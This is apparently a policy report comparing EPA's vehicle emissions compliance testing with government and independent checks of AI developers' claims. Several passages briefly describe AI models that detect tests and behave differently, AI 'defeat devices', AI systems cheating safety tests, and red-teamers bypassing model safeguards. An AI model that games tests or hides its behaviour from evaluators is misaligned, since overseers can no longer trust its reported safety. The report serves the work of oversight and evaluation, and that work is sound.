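EPA checks cars and light trucks with a few dozen compliance staff and one main laboratory. Manufacturers pay fees toward the cost, but the money goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides separately how much EPA can spend.

### A few dozen specialists

Between 2012 and 2016, EPA had 31 to 41 people working on light-duty compliance, according to *After VW, EPA Ramps Up Its Vehicle Testing Program*, an EHS Daily Advisor trade article that takes the figures from a 2018 audit by the EPA Office of Inspector General. In the audit, the office described staff levels as static while certificate applications and the number of cars on the road grew. Special testing then added to the work.

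According to EPA's 2021 filing on in-use testing, a full-time employee in the office that runs the programme cost an average of $152,360 a year. At that rate, 31 to 41 people would cost $4.7 million to $6.2 million. EPA issued 543 federal certificates for model year 2025, so even a staff of 41 would have about 13 certificates each, in addition to work on used cars, defect reports and investigations.

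New staff can learn the test procedures fairly quickly, but it takes them much longer to learn to recognise a wrong explanation from a manufacturer. The engineers who became suspicious of an unusually complex carburettor, or of Toyota's short description of its leak monitor, had to know other companies' designs. Feedback is also slow. An engineer who approves a company's method of ageing parts for model year 2027 may wait until about 2032 for the last high-mileage results from customers' cars, so someone who leaves after three years never finds out whether the decision was right.

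EPA has conflict-of-interest rules, but it keeps this knowledge from car companies mainly by retaining its staff. Byron Bunker directed the compliance division in 2018 and still held a similar post in March 2026. Federal law bars former officials from representing a company before the government in a specific case they worked on, but it doesn't stop an engineer from joining a manufacturer and explaining how EPA makes decisions. An agency that depends on a small, experienced team is therefore vulnerable if several people leave at once.

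### What the Ann Arbor laboratory can do

The laboratory has a hot test cell with heat lamps on the ceiling, a cold cell for tests below freezing, rollers for heavy vehicles, and equipment for testing engines and fuels. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory Has Taken Steps* (2021) reports that the laboratory ran 2,267 light-duty tests in 2019, against an annual target of 2,600, or about ten each working day. The 2019 count excludes January, when EPA's funding had lapsed.

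Only 712 of those tests, or 31 per cent, were valid compliance tests of new or used cars. The rest included research for new rules, comparisons with other laboratories and invalid tests. The same equipment serves all these purposes, so a busy laboratory may do little compliance testing, as happened with heavy engines in the 1990s.

### The cost of testing one owner's car

In the 2021 filing, EPA put the cost of its in-use testing at $992,540 a year. About $764,000 went to the contractor, which covered payments to owners and a fleet of about nine loan cars. The other $228,540 paid for one and a half EPA employees to oversee the work. Dividing the total by the 127 cars tested in fiscal year 2018 gives about $7,800 per car, or $2,600 to $3,900 for each of a car's two or three test sequences.

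These figures seem to leave out the laboratory's own staff and equipment. The formula EPA uses to set its fees gives a much higher estimate. It allows about $7.9 million a year for in-use testing of light vehicles, which would be about $62,000 per car if all of it went on 127 cars. That is probably too high, because EPA's in-use work also includes reviewing the manufacturers' own results. The true cost of testing a car probably lies between the two estimates.

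Payments to owners are a small part of either figure. By December 2024, EPA (2024) had stopped offering loan cars and was paying owners $75 a day, partly to make up for it. Borrowing 150 cars for two weeks each at that rate costs $157,500. EPA suggested in 2021 that low payments might be one reason so few owners replied. Doubling the $75 rate would add about $1,050 per car, which may be worthwhile if it brings in owners who would otherwise not reply.

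### How EPA and CARB set their fees

A manufacturer that applies for a federal certificate for a group of cars or light trucks in 2027 will pay $31,910, according to EPA's *Adjustment of the Motor Vehicle and Engine Compliance Program Fees* (2026). The fee has one part for certification and fuel economy work and another for in-use testing. EPA calculates each part as:

1.169 × (O + L × I) ÷ N

O is the operating cost, including fixed laboratory costs. L is the labour cost at 2002 prices, and I adjusts it for inflation since then, by a factor of 1.79 for the 2027 fee. The factor of 1.169 adds EPA's overheads, and N is the average number of certificates issued for model years 2024 and 2025.

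| | Certification and fuel economy | In-use testing |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $3.32 million | $2.86 million |
| Labour at 2002 prices | $2.55 million | $2.18 million |
| Labour after inflation | $4.57 million | $3.91 million |
| Total with overheads | $9.22 million | $7.92 million |
| Average number of certificates | 537.5 | 536.5 |
| Cost per certificate | $17,154 | $14,756 |

The fee formula divides a fixed sum by the number of certificates EPA issues. If manufacturers merged their test groups and applied for half as many certificates, the fee for each would eventually double. Merging groups therefore saves the industry very little in fees, although one company can save money at the others' expense.

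A flat fee would heavily burden a company that sells only a few cars. Under eCFR's *Fees for Vehicle and Engine Compliance Programs* (2026), if the full fee would exceed 1 per cent of the cars' expected retail value, the manufacturer instead pays 1 per cent of that value or $750, whichever is greater. A company that plans to sell 50 cars at $40,000 each would pay $20,000.

California charges more, with a fee of $50,309 for a new light-duty test group in model year 2027 (California Air Resources Board, 2025). The fee is $12,577 for a zero-emission group or for a group carried over from the previous year, which presumably takes less work to review. A company therefore pays the two agencies $82,219 for a new petrol group, which is $1.64 per car if it sells 50,000 cars and $164 if it sells 500.

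CARB raises its whole fee with inflation each year, but EPA's formula raises only the labour costs. If EPA also adjusted the operating costs for inflation since 2002, its fee would be about $42,600.

### Where the money goes

Under the U.S. Code (2020), EPA's fees go into a special Treasury fund, and the agency can spend them only if Congress appropriates the money. Congress had not done so by 2011, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Update Its Fees Rule* (2011). Congress instead paid for the programme from general funds. The special fund had grown to $275 million by the end of fiscal year 2010.

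In fiscal year 2010, EPA collected $18.4 million in fees, but it estimated that checking vehicles and engines of all kinds cost $24.9 million. The fee formula left out $4.1 million of the costs. The other $2.4 million of the shortfall came from reduced fees for small manufacturers and changes in the number of certificates. The Inspector General recommended a new fee rule that would recover more. EPA agreed and revised the rule in 2021, but the current version still adjusts only labour costs for inflation.

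EPA issued 32 per cent more certificates in 2010 than in 2004, but under this arrangement the extra applications did not automatically bring it any money to review them. If Congress cuts the programme's budget, manufacturers can go on paying the same fees for less checking.

Keeping the fees separate from EPA's budget is also useful because it leaves the agency with no direct financial reason to approve a car. EPA refunds the whole fee if a manufacturer fails to get a certificate for any reason. If the fees funded the agency, each refusal would cost it $31,910, and a large manufacturer with many test groups would be an important source of income. A fund that Congress had to spend on compliance, with no refund for refused applications, could give EPA steadier money without rewarding it for approvals.

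### What it costs per test group and per car

The simplest estimate comes from the fee formula, which puts EPA's yearly cost for light vehicles at about $17.1 million ($9.22 million plus $7.92 million). With roughly 537 certificates, that is $31,910 for each test group. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so the cost is about $1.07 per vehicle.

This is probably too low, because the operating costs have not risen with inflation and the formula missed about a sixth of EPA's actual costs in 2010. EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026) lists $109.8 million for the whole vehicle and fuel programme in 2026. That is far too high an estimate of the cost of checking cars, because it also pays for writing standards, regulating fuels and overseeing other kinds of engine.

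Manufacturers spend more on complying than EPA spends on checking them. In January 2026, EPA (2026) asked the White House budget office to extend its permission to collect manufacturers' test results and other reports. EPA estimated the cost to manufacturers at $80.4 million a year, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the request.

| Cost counted | Total per year | Per test group | Per car sold |
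|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's work on light vehicles, by the fee formula | $17.1 million | $31,910 | $1.07 |
| EPA's whole vehicle and fuel programme | $109.8 million | $204,000 | $6.86 |
| Manufacturers' reports and tests for EPA | $80.4 million | $150,000 | $5.03 |

The programme's total already includes the work that the fees are supposed to cover, so adding the first two rows would count that work twice. The total excludes CARB's costs. The federal government almost certainly spends less than $7 per new car on checking emissions, and quite possibly less than $2. Daimler's civil penalty of $875 million was about eight times the federal programme's yearly budget.

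### What happens when testing shrinks

EPA tested 47 classes of used cars in 2007 but only 25 in 2013. Tight resources may explain some of the fall. EPA's transportation office told the Inspector General in 2021 that resources were the most persistent limit on its testing, but that laboratory upgrades and trouble with contracts had also reduced testing at times. Either of those could also have contributed to the fall, or staff could have chosen to concentrate on other work.

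The pandemic is a clearer case because the reason testing stopped is known. The laboratory closed in March 2020 and began to reopen in September. By the end of the year, vehicle testing was back to about 60 per cent of capacity.

| | 2019 | 2020 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All light-duty tests at Ann Arbor | 2,267 | 670 | 70% |
| Vehicles in EPA's pre-sale confirmatory tests | 146 | 43 | 71% |
| Used cars that EPA tested | 102 | 27 | 74% |
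| Customers' cars that manufacturers tested | 2,132 | 1,187 | 44% |

At three to five cars per class, 27 used cars would cover only five to nine classes nationwide. The number of tests manufacturers ran fell less than the number EPA ran, so EPA was relying more on their results while it could check fewer of them.

EPA restarted pre-sale tests first. This was sensible, since a delayed certificate can hold up a new model, but it meant that tests of used cars resumed later. The agency also let manufacturers run their own in-use tests on the riskiest test groups first, judging risk by factors such as sales and vulnerable technology. It audited some laboratories by video, though it acknowledged that this was no substitute for testing cars and visiting in person.

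When the EPA Office of Inspector General asked what harm the closure had done, EPA could not put a number on it but said the lost capacity "certainly did increase the risk of noncompliance". The number of possible violations under investigation had not fallen in 2020. EPA thought it might fall later, because an odd test result often takes more than a year to become a formal allegation. A cut in testing can therefore look harmless for a year or two, while staff work through suspicious results found before the cut.

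### Budgets and legal authority in late 2026

The Trump administration has proposed much deeper cuts for EPA as a whole than for its vehicle programme. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, EPA (2026) requested 12,500 staff and $4.2 billion, 52 per cent below the 2026 level. The request for the vehicle and fuel programme was $104.0 million, 5 per cent less than in 2026 and 7 per cent less than the $111.6 million EPA spent in 2025, before allowing for inflation. Congress can set different amounts.

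The vehicle programme has also lost some support from elsewhere in the agency. EPA's Atmospheric Protection Program, which had helped with vehicle emissions and fuel economy compliance, received no money in 2026. EPA plans to do the legally required parts of that work in its other clean air programmes. The agency has also moved scientists from its central research office into the offices that run its regulatory programmes. The Ann Arbor laboratory was already part of one of those offices, so that change affects it less directly.

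Staffing is harder to judge because the account that funds the vehicle programme also pays for research on water, chemicals and much else. That account paid for 2,042 staff-years in 2025, and EPA estimates 1,174 for 2026, a fall of more than 40 per cent. The vehicle programme's budget barely changed between those years, which suggests that it lost a smaller share of its staff, but experienced engineers may still have left.

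The end of federal greenhouse gas standards in February 2026 probably saves the laboratory less work than it might seem to. EPA no longer has to check greenhouse gas credits for new cars, but it still has to run the city and highway tests in which engineers measure carbon dioxide, because they also use those tests for other pollutants and fuel economy. In *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance*, EPA told the White House budget office that the law requires it to run both its emissions and its fuel economy programmes.

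The EPA (2026) proposal to delay the Tier 4 limits would change the test protocols for certification and give the laboratory more time to prepare for the stricter particulate limit.

The budget figures do not show how many cars EPA tested in 2025 or 2026. EPA's published figure of about 150 owners' cars a year is close to the laboratory's pre-pandemic target of 144. But in 2019 the laboratory tested 102 cars against that same target, so a target or a round figure is weak evidence of how many cars it tested. A count of valid tests, separated into new cars, used cars and special tests, would be much more informative than the budget.

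California's programme faces a legal threat as well as any financial one. Congress voted in 2025 to overturn several of the state's waivers, and EPA sent Congress more waivers in June 2026. Losing a waiver stops California from enforcing the rule it covers, but the state can still run the rest of its programme. CARB was still planning to certify cars when it set its fees for model year 2027. But if it lost enough of its rules, it would have less reason to certify cars separately and a weaker case for charging manufacturers $50,309 per test group.

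That would matter to EPA too, because CARB helped expose Volkswagen, Daimler and Cummins. California could not easily make up for federal cuts either, since it has relied on EPA for pre-sale retests.

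## How AI developers' claims are checked today

EPA can call in a car for testing before it goes on sale and refuse to certify it if it fails. No federal law gives an agency that power over AI models. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a major model, it runs its own tests and publishes the results in a document called a system card, often more than a hundred pages long. The company chooses most of the tests, the settings and the version of the model, and decides which outside testers to invite before release.

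Some of this reporting is now required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes developers of the most advanced models publish a report with each new model and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act did not create a laboratory to check the reports.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability claim is about what a model can do, such as solving 90 per cent of a set of exam questions. If the questions are public and the model is on sale, anyone who can pay for the computing can repeat the test. The result depends on how much text the model may produce while reasoning, the instructions it gets, and the "scaffold" (the software that lets it use tools and work in steps). The US government's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tends to get lower scores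 than other testers on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and says differences in these settings are the likely cause (CAISI, 2026).

Dangerous capabilities are harder to retest. The public version of a model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, so a low score can result from either the model's safeguards or a lack of ability. To tell which, a tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off, and developers give that to very few outsiders.

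Behaviour claims are about how safely a model acts when it could do otherwise, for example whether it deceives users or exceeds its permissions. Outsiders can run their own scenarios on a released model, but they usually see only a summary of its reasoning, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. If a model misbehaves on average once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

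Safeguard claims concern the protections around a model, such as filters that block harmful requests. Outsiders can test the filters by attacking them, but a successful attack looks like misuse, and they may lose their accounts. They can't test how well a company monitors its customers or prevents theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without documents, interviews and access to the company's systems.

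| Type of claim | What outsiders can retest | What they need the developer's help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Public tests on released models | Unreleased models and versions without safeguards |
| Behaviour | Their own scenarios on released models | Full records of the model's reasoning, and its use inside the company |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters | Monitoring of accounts, and security of the weights |

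Open-weight models are an exception to much of this. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, read its full reasoning and try to remove its safeguards.

### The American testing centre

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) traces to a 2023 executive order. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its published tests use the name CAISI.

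The centre has a weak legal basis because it currently depends on decisions by the executive branch, which could also close it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill that would write the centre into law.

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Their agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI can therefore measure capabilities that most outside testers cannot, as long as the developer cooperates.

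An interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) carries out the tests under CAISI's oversight. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among other agencies. The group has not disclosed which tests it will use, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That is less than the $17.1 million that EPA's fee formula allows for checking cars and light trucks. One director left in April 2026 after days in the job, his successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

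In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would start answering to two White House officials (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might alter or tone down its findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money.

### What the US government publishes

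In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links the order to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

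CAISI and its British counterpart still published a joint report on a Chinese model in July, during the pause. But ABC News reported that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

The evaluations CAISI has published are mostly of Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3. American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. The last full government reports on pre-release tests of American models covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which Britain and the United States tested jointly in late 2024. The public therefore has very little official information about whether American companies' system cards are accurate.

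The choice of models also gives CAISI an incentive to find American ones ahead. When its 2025 report found DeepSeek behind its American rivals, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, as saying the report showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI has more need to show its methods when the official in charge celebrates one kind of result, even though that doesn't make its measurements wrong.

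Much of the American system is now secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed in June, created a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

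In August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework for this access, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use, or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

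There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If a test of hacking ability were published, attackers could use it to choose a model, and developers could train their models on the questions. But secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance do the assessments, while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would preserve secrecy and add a second opinion, but cause some delay.

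"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as in effect requiring approval before release. It also reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the developers choose and pay those auditors, the arrangement will resemble the in-use tests that manufacturers run themselves more than those run by EPA.

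NIST is also building a more open check. In July it unveiled an AI Technology Evaluation that will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen, which removes one common source of inflated scores.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also relies on developers' consent. It is a research unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power to demand a model. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models since 2023.

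By late 2025 the institute's staff had bypassed the safeguards of every system they had tested, but the effort needed had risen a great deal. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a general way past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A developer's claim that its safeguards have improved may therefore be true even though a determined expert can still break them.

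The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents provided are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model could pose such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The Commission can demand access to a model through the interface customers use or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. It could use these powers to check all three kinds of claim, because the Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce systemic risks and protect their models from theft. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,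 whichever is higher.

The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can easily do this if the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot get back weights that people have already downloaded.

The Act does not require every model to be certified before it goes on sale, and it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers are therefore better suited to investigating a model already in use than to delaying a new one.

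### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three ways to give American testing a legal basis, but none is law. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them as they stood on 4 December:

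| Bill | Main backers | Status | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Introduced in July, since revised | Least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | New bill | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |

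The MONITOR Act is most like EPA's certificate, because a developer would have to wait for permission. The SAFE AI Act would give the government the best view of behaviour and safeguards, since evaluators inside a company could examine unreleased models and internal systems. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

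The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. The original bill, H.R. 9925, required model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grew with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. It also notes that the July text would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models.

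Any of these bills would need a much larger testing body than the present one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar plan, in which a testing requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry. The claim about independence seems right, but the assessors' speed would depend on funding from Congress, and a centre with $10 million a year would struggle.

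In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

### Independent testers

Organisations with no legal powers do much of the public checking. Artificial Analysis, a company that sells data and advice on AI, runs the same set of tests on most notable models soon after release and combines the results into an index. Because it uses the same method for every model, its results are easier to compare than figures from different companies' system cards. It mostly measures capability, along with speed and price.

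Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, runs difficult tests, including FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems that it keeps largely private. FrontierMath is not fully independent of AI developers, because OpenAI paid for the first 300 problems and had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch AI apologised in January 2025 for not telling the contributing mathematicians about this sooner. It held back about 50 problems to check whether OpenAI's models did equally well on questions the company had not seen.

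METR, another non-profit, studies how well models work on their own and whether they might escape human control. Its best-known measure, the "time horizon", is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. METR sometimes gets access to models before release. For OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning and received written answers about how OpenAI had trained it, so it could check claims about the model's behaviour that a customer could not check. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it.

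METR disclosed this condition, and there is no sign that OpenAI used it to suppress a finding. But a tester that depends on a company for early access has a reason to avoid offending it. Using only the public product leaves a tester freer to criticise, but the tester sees much less.

### When the retest gave a different result

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and reported that it had solved just over 25 per cent of FrontierMath, when no other model had solved more than about 2 per cent. Epoch AI tested the version OpenAI released in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 per cent.

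Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between the two scores. OpenAI's figure probably came from an older set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI used 290. With samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 percentage points, so the gap is roughly four times what chance would typically produce. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or an easier mix of problems. The higher figure got the attention, but OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower one close to Epoch AI's, so the company had not hidden it.

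The model had changed too. An OpenAI employee said the released o3 was tuned for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, scored the December version at 76 per cent on its cheaper setting and the released version at 53 per cent on medium effort. The foundation used the same test both times, so its methods are unlikely to explain the drop. It confirmed with OpenAI that the two were different models, and the released one also used less computing power.

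Meta's Llama 4 is a clearer case of testing one version and releasing another. In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick had come second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty replies full of emojis. When LMArena tested the version Meta had released, it came 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. LMArena also tightened its own rules.

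*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before launching Llama 4. Choosing the highest-scoring variant can by itself inflate a score. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Hyundai and Kia gained in much the same way when they kept their most favourable coastdown runs. LMArena disputed parts of the study and defended letting developers test before release.

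In 2026, CAISI retested DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek had reported that the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found its performance closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek had not inflated the score that CAISI rechecked. To make sure it was running the model properly, CAISI repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, and reproduced the company's result. The gap came from the choice of tests:

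| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (public mathematics problems) | 97% | 92% |
| PortBench (CAISI's private programming tasks) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private reasoning puzzles) | 46% | 63% |

CAISI uses a statistical model from educational testing to combine results. In this model, the chance of success depends on the difference between the AI's ability and the difficulty of the task. On CAISI's scale, each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of success, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76 per cent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

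DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model, or the model may have learned from public test questions in its training data. CAISI's figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not choose them based on the results. But it weighted five subjects equally, and a user who cares mainly about mathematics would judge the model more favorably. Outsiders also can't reproduce the PortBench result while the tasks stay private.

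Testers sometimes deliberately use a different version of a model from the one available to the public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after Moonshot released the model and before the planned publication of its weights, compared Kimi K3 with American models. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the strongest models gained full control an average of 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. A customer using the public American models might get refusals instead, so the American models' scores describe versions that most people cannot use.

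The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. More testing could narrow that range, but it would not reverse the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

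### No random draw

No government is known to choose AI models for retesting at random. CAISI and the UK institute test models that developers agree to share, and they also test openly available models that they find interesting. The European Commission needs a reason related to compliance or systemic risk to test a model. The American framework is secret, but participation is voluntary, so it can't draw at random from the whole industry. Published summaries of the three bills don't mention random selection.

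Existing checks concentrate on the most capable models and the risks that worry governments most, such as cyberattacks. That is a sensible use of small budgets, but a developer that exaggerates a less prominent claim, such as how rarely its model misleads users, has little reason to expect an official retest.

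## Which parts of emissions testing carry over to AI

A government could check AI developers much as EPA checks car makers. It would let them test their own models, retest a few without saying in advance which, and act against any developer whose report turned out to be wrong. For a small number of retests to keep a large number of reports honest, six things have to be true:

1. An agreed test can measure the claim.
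2. The model that the regulator tests is the one that the developer releases.
3. The developer can't predict which models the regulator will choose.
4. The model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.
5. The regulator has the skill and the access to run the test.
6. A failed test leads to a remedy.

Most cars meet these conditions fairly well, but cars with defeat devices behave differently in a test than on the road. For AI models, unpredictable selection is probably the easiest condition to meet and consistent behaviour the hardest. The other conditions depend largely on powers that few governments have.

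### Writers who compare AI models with cars

Early comparisons focused on the Volkswagen emissions scandal. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, compared it to AI systems that had cheated safety tests. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe the routine system, in which car makers verify their own fuel economy figures and EPA audits them. They see a growing consensus that AI would benefit from something similar. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched all federal agencies for useful case studies and included EPA.

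*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) develops the comparison furthest. It defines an AI defeat device by three elements: a way to distinguish tests from real use, a concealed change in behaviour, and a gap that makes the test result look better than it should. Ferrara would borrow several tools from emissions enforcement, including tests that check for differences between test and real-use behaviour, and strict liability, which makes a company responsible without proof of intent. By May 2026 the comparison had reached popular newsletter articles such as *Your AI knows when it is being tested* (Illingworth, 2026).

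Most of these writers focus on cheating and say less about routine retests of a small sample. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) does weigh the case for random spot checks, but it takes its precedents from nuclear safeguards, food hygiene and drug factories.

### A test with no limit in grams per mile

EPA compares a car's result with the legal limit and with the figure the maker reported. AI has no equivalent of the limit of 30 milligrams per mile. There is no agreed limit on how often a model may deceive its users or how much it may help a hacker. A critic could fairly object that a model can't fail a test that has no pass mark.

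A regulator can spot-check a reported figure even when no legal limit applies to it. Hyundai and Kia were penalized because their mileage claims were wrong, not because their cars used too much fuel. A regulator could likewise hold an AI developer to the results in its system card. The card would have to describe each test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including the model version, the tools and computing power available to it, and the number of attempts.

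Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that the claim is true and decides beforehand how much evidence would overturn it. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 harmful requests on its model and reports that the model refuses 98 per cent of them. The regulator tries 1,000 new requests of the same kind and gets 97 per cent. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the claim stands. A result of 92 per cent would be about six standard errors below the developer's figure, which is far too large a difference to attribute to chance.

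A regulator that runs many tests will sometimes wrongly accuse an honest company. If each retest has a 5 per cent chance of failing an honest developer, 12 retests have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false accusation. Allowing a second run after a failure, as EPA does, cuts this to about 3 per cent if the errors in the two runs are independent.

Fixed tests also go out of date. In 2016 Christopher Grundler of EPA told members of the European Parliament that experts had widely regarded Europe's test cycle as inadequate since the 1990s, Fortune (2016) reported. AI tests can become outdated much faster. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warns that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. There will be no agreed test for a capability that nobody expected. Spot-checks are therefore a poor way to find what a system card omits, though they can correct its errors.

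### Identical copies and changing versions

Two cars from the same test group differ slightly when they leave the factory and more as they age, so EPA borrows several to test. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a regulator needs to test only one, and the developer can't blame a bad result on an owner's neglect.

AI models vary in other ways. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and its behaviour depends on its settings, tools and instructions. Suppose a company sells three versions of a model, each with four levels of reasoning effort and with or without web access. That makes 24 configurations, so a regulator interested in 20 kinds of behaviour has 480 combinations to sample from.

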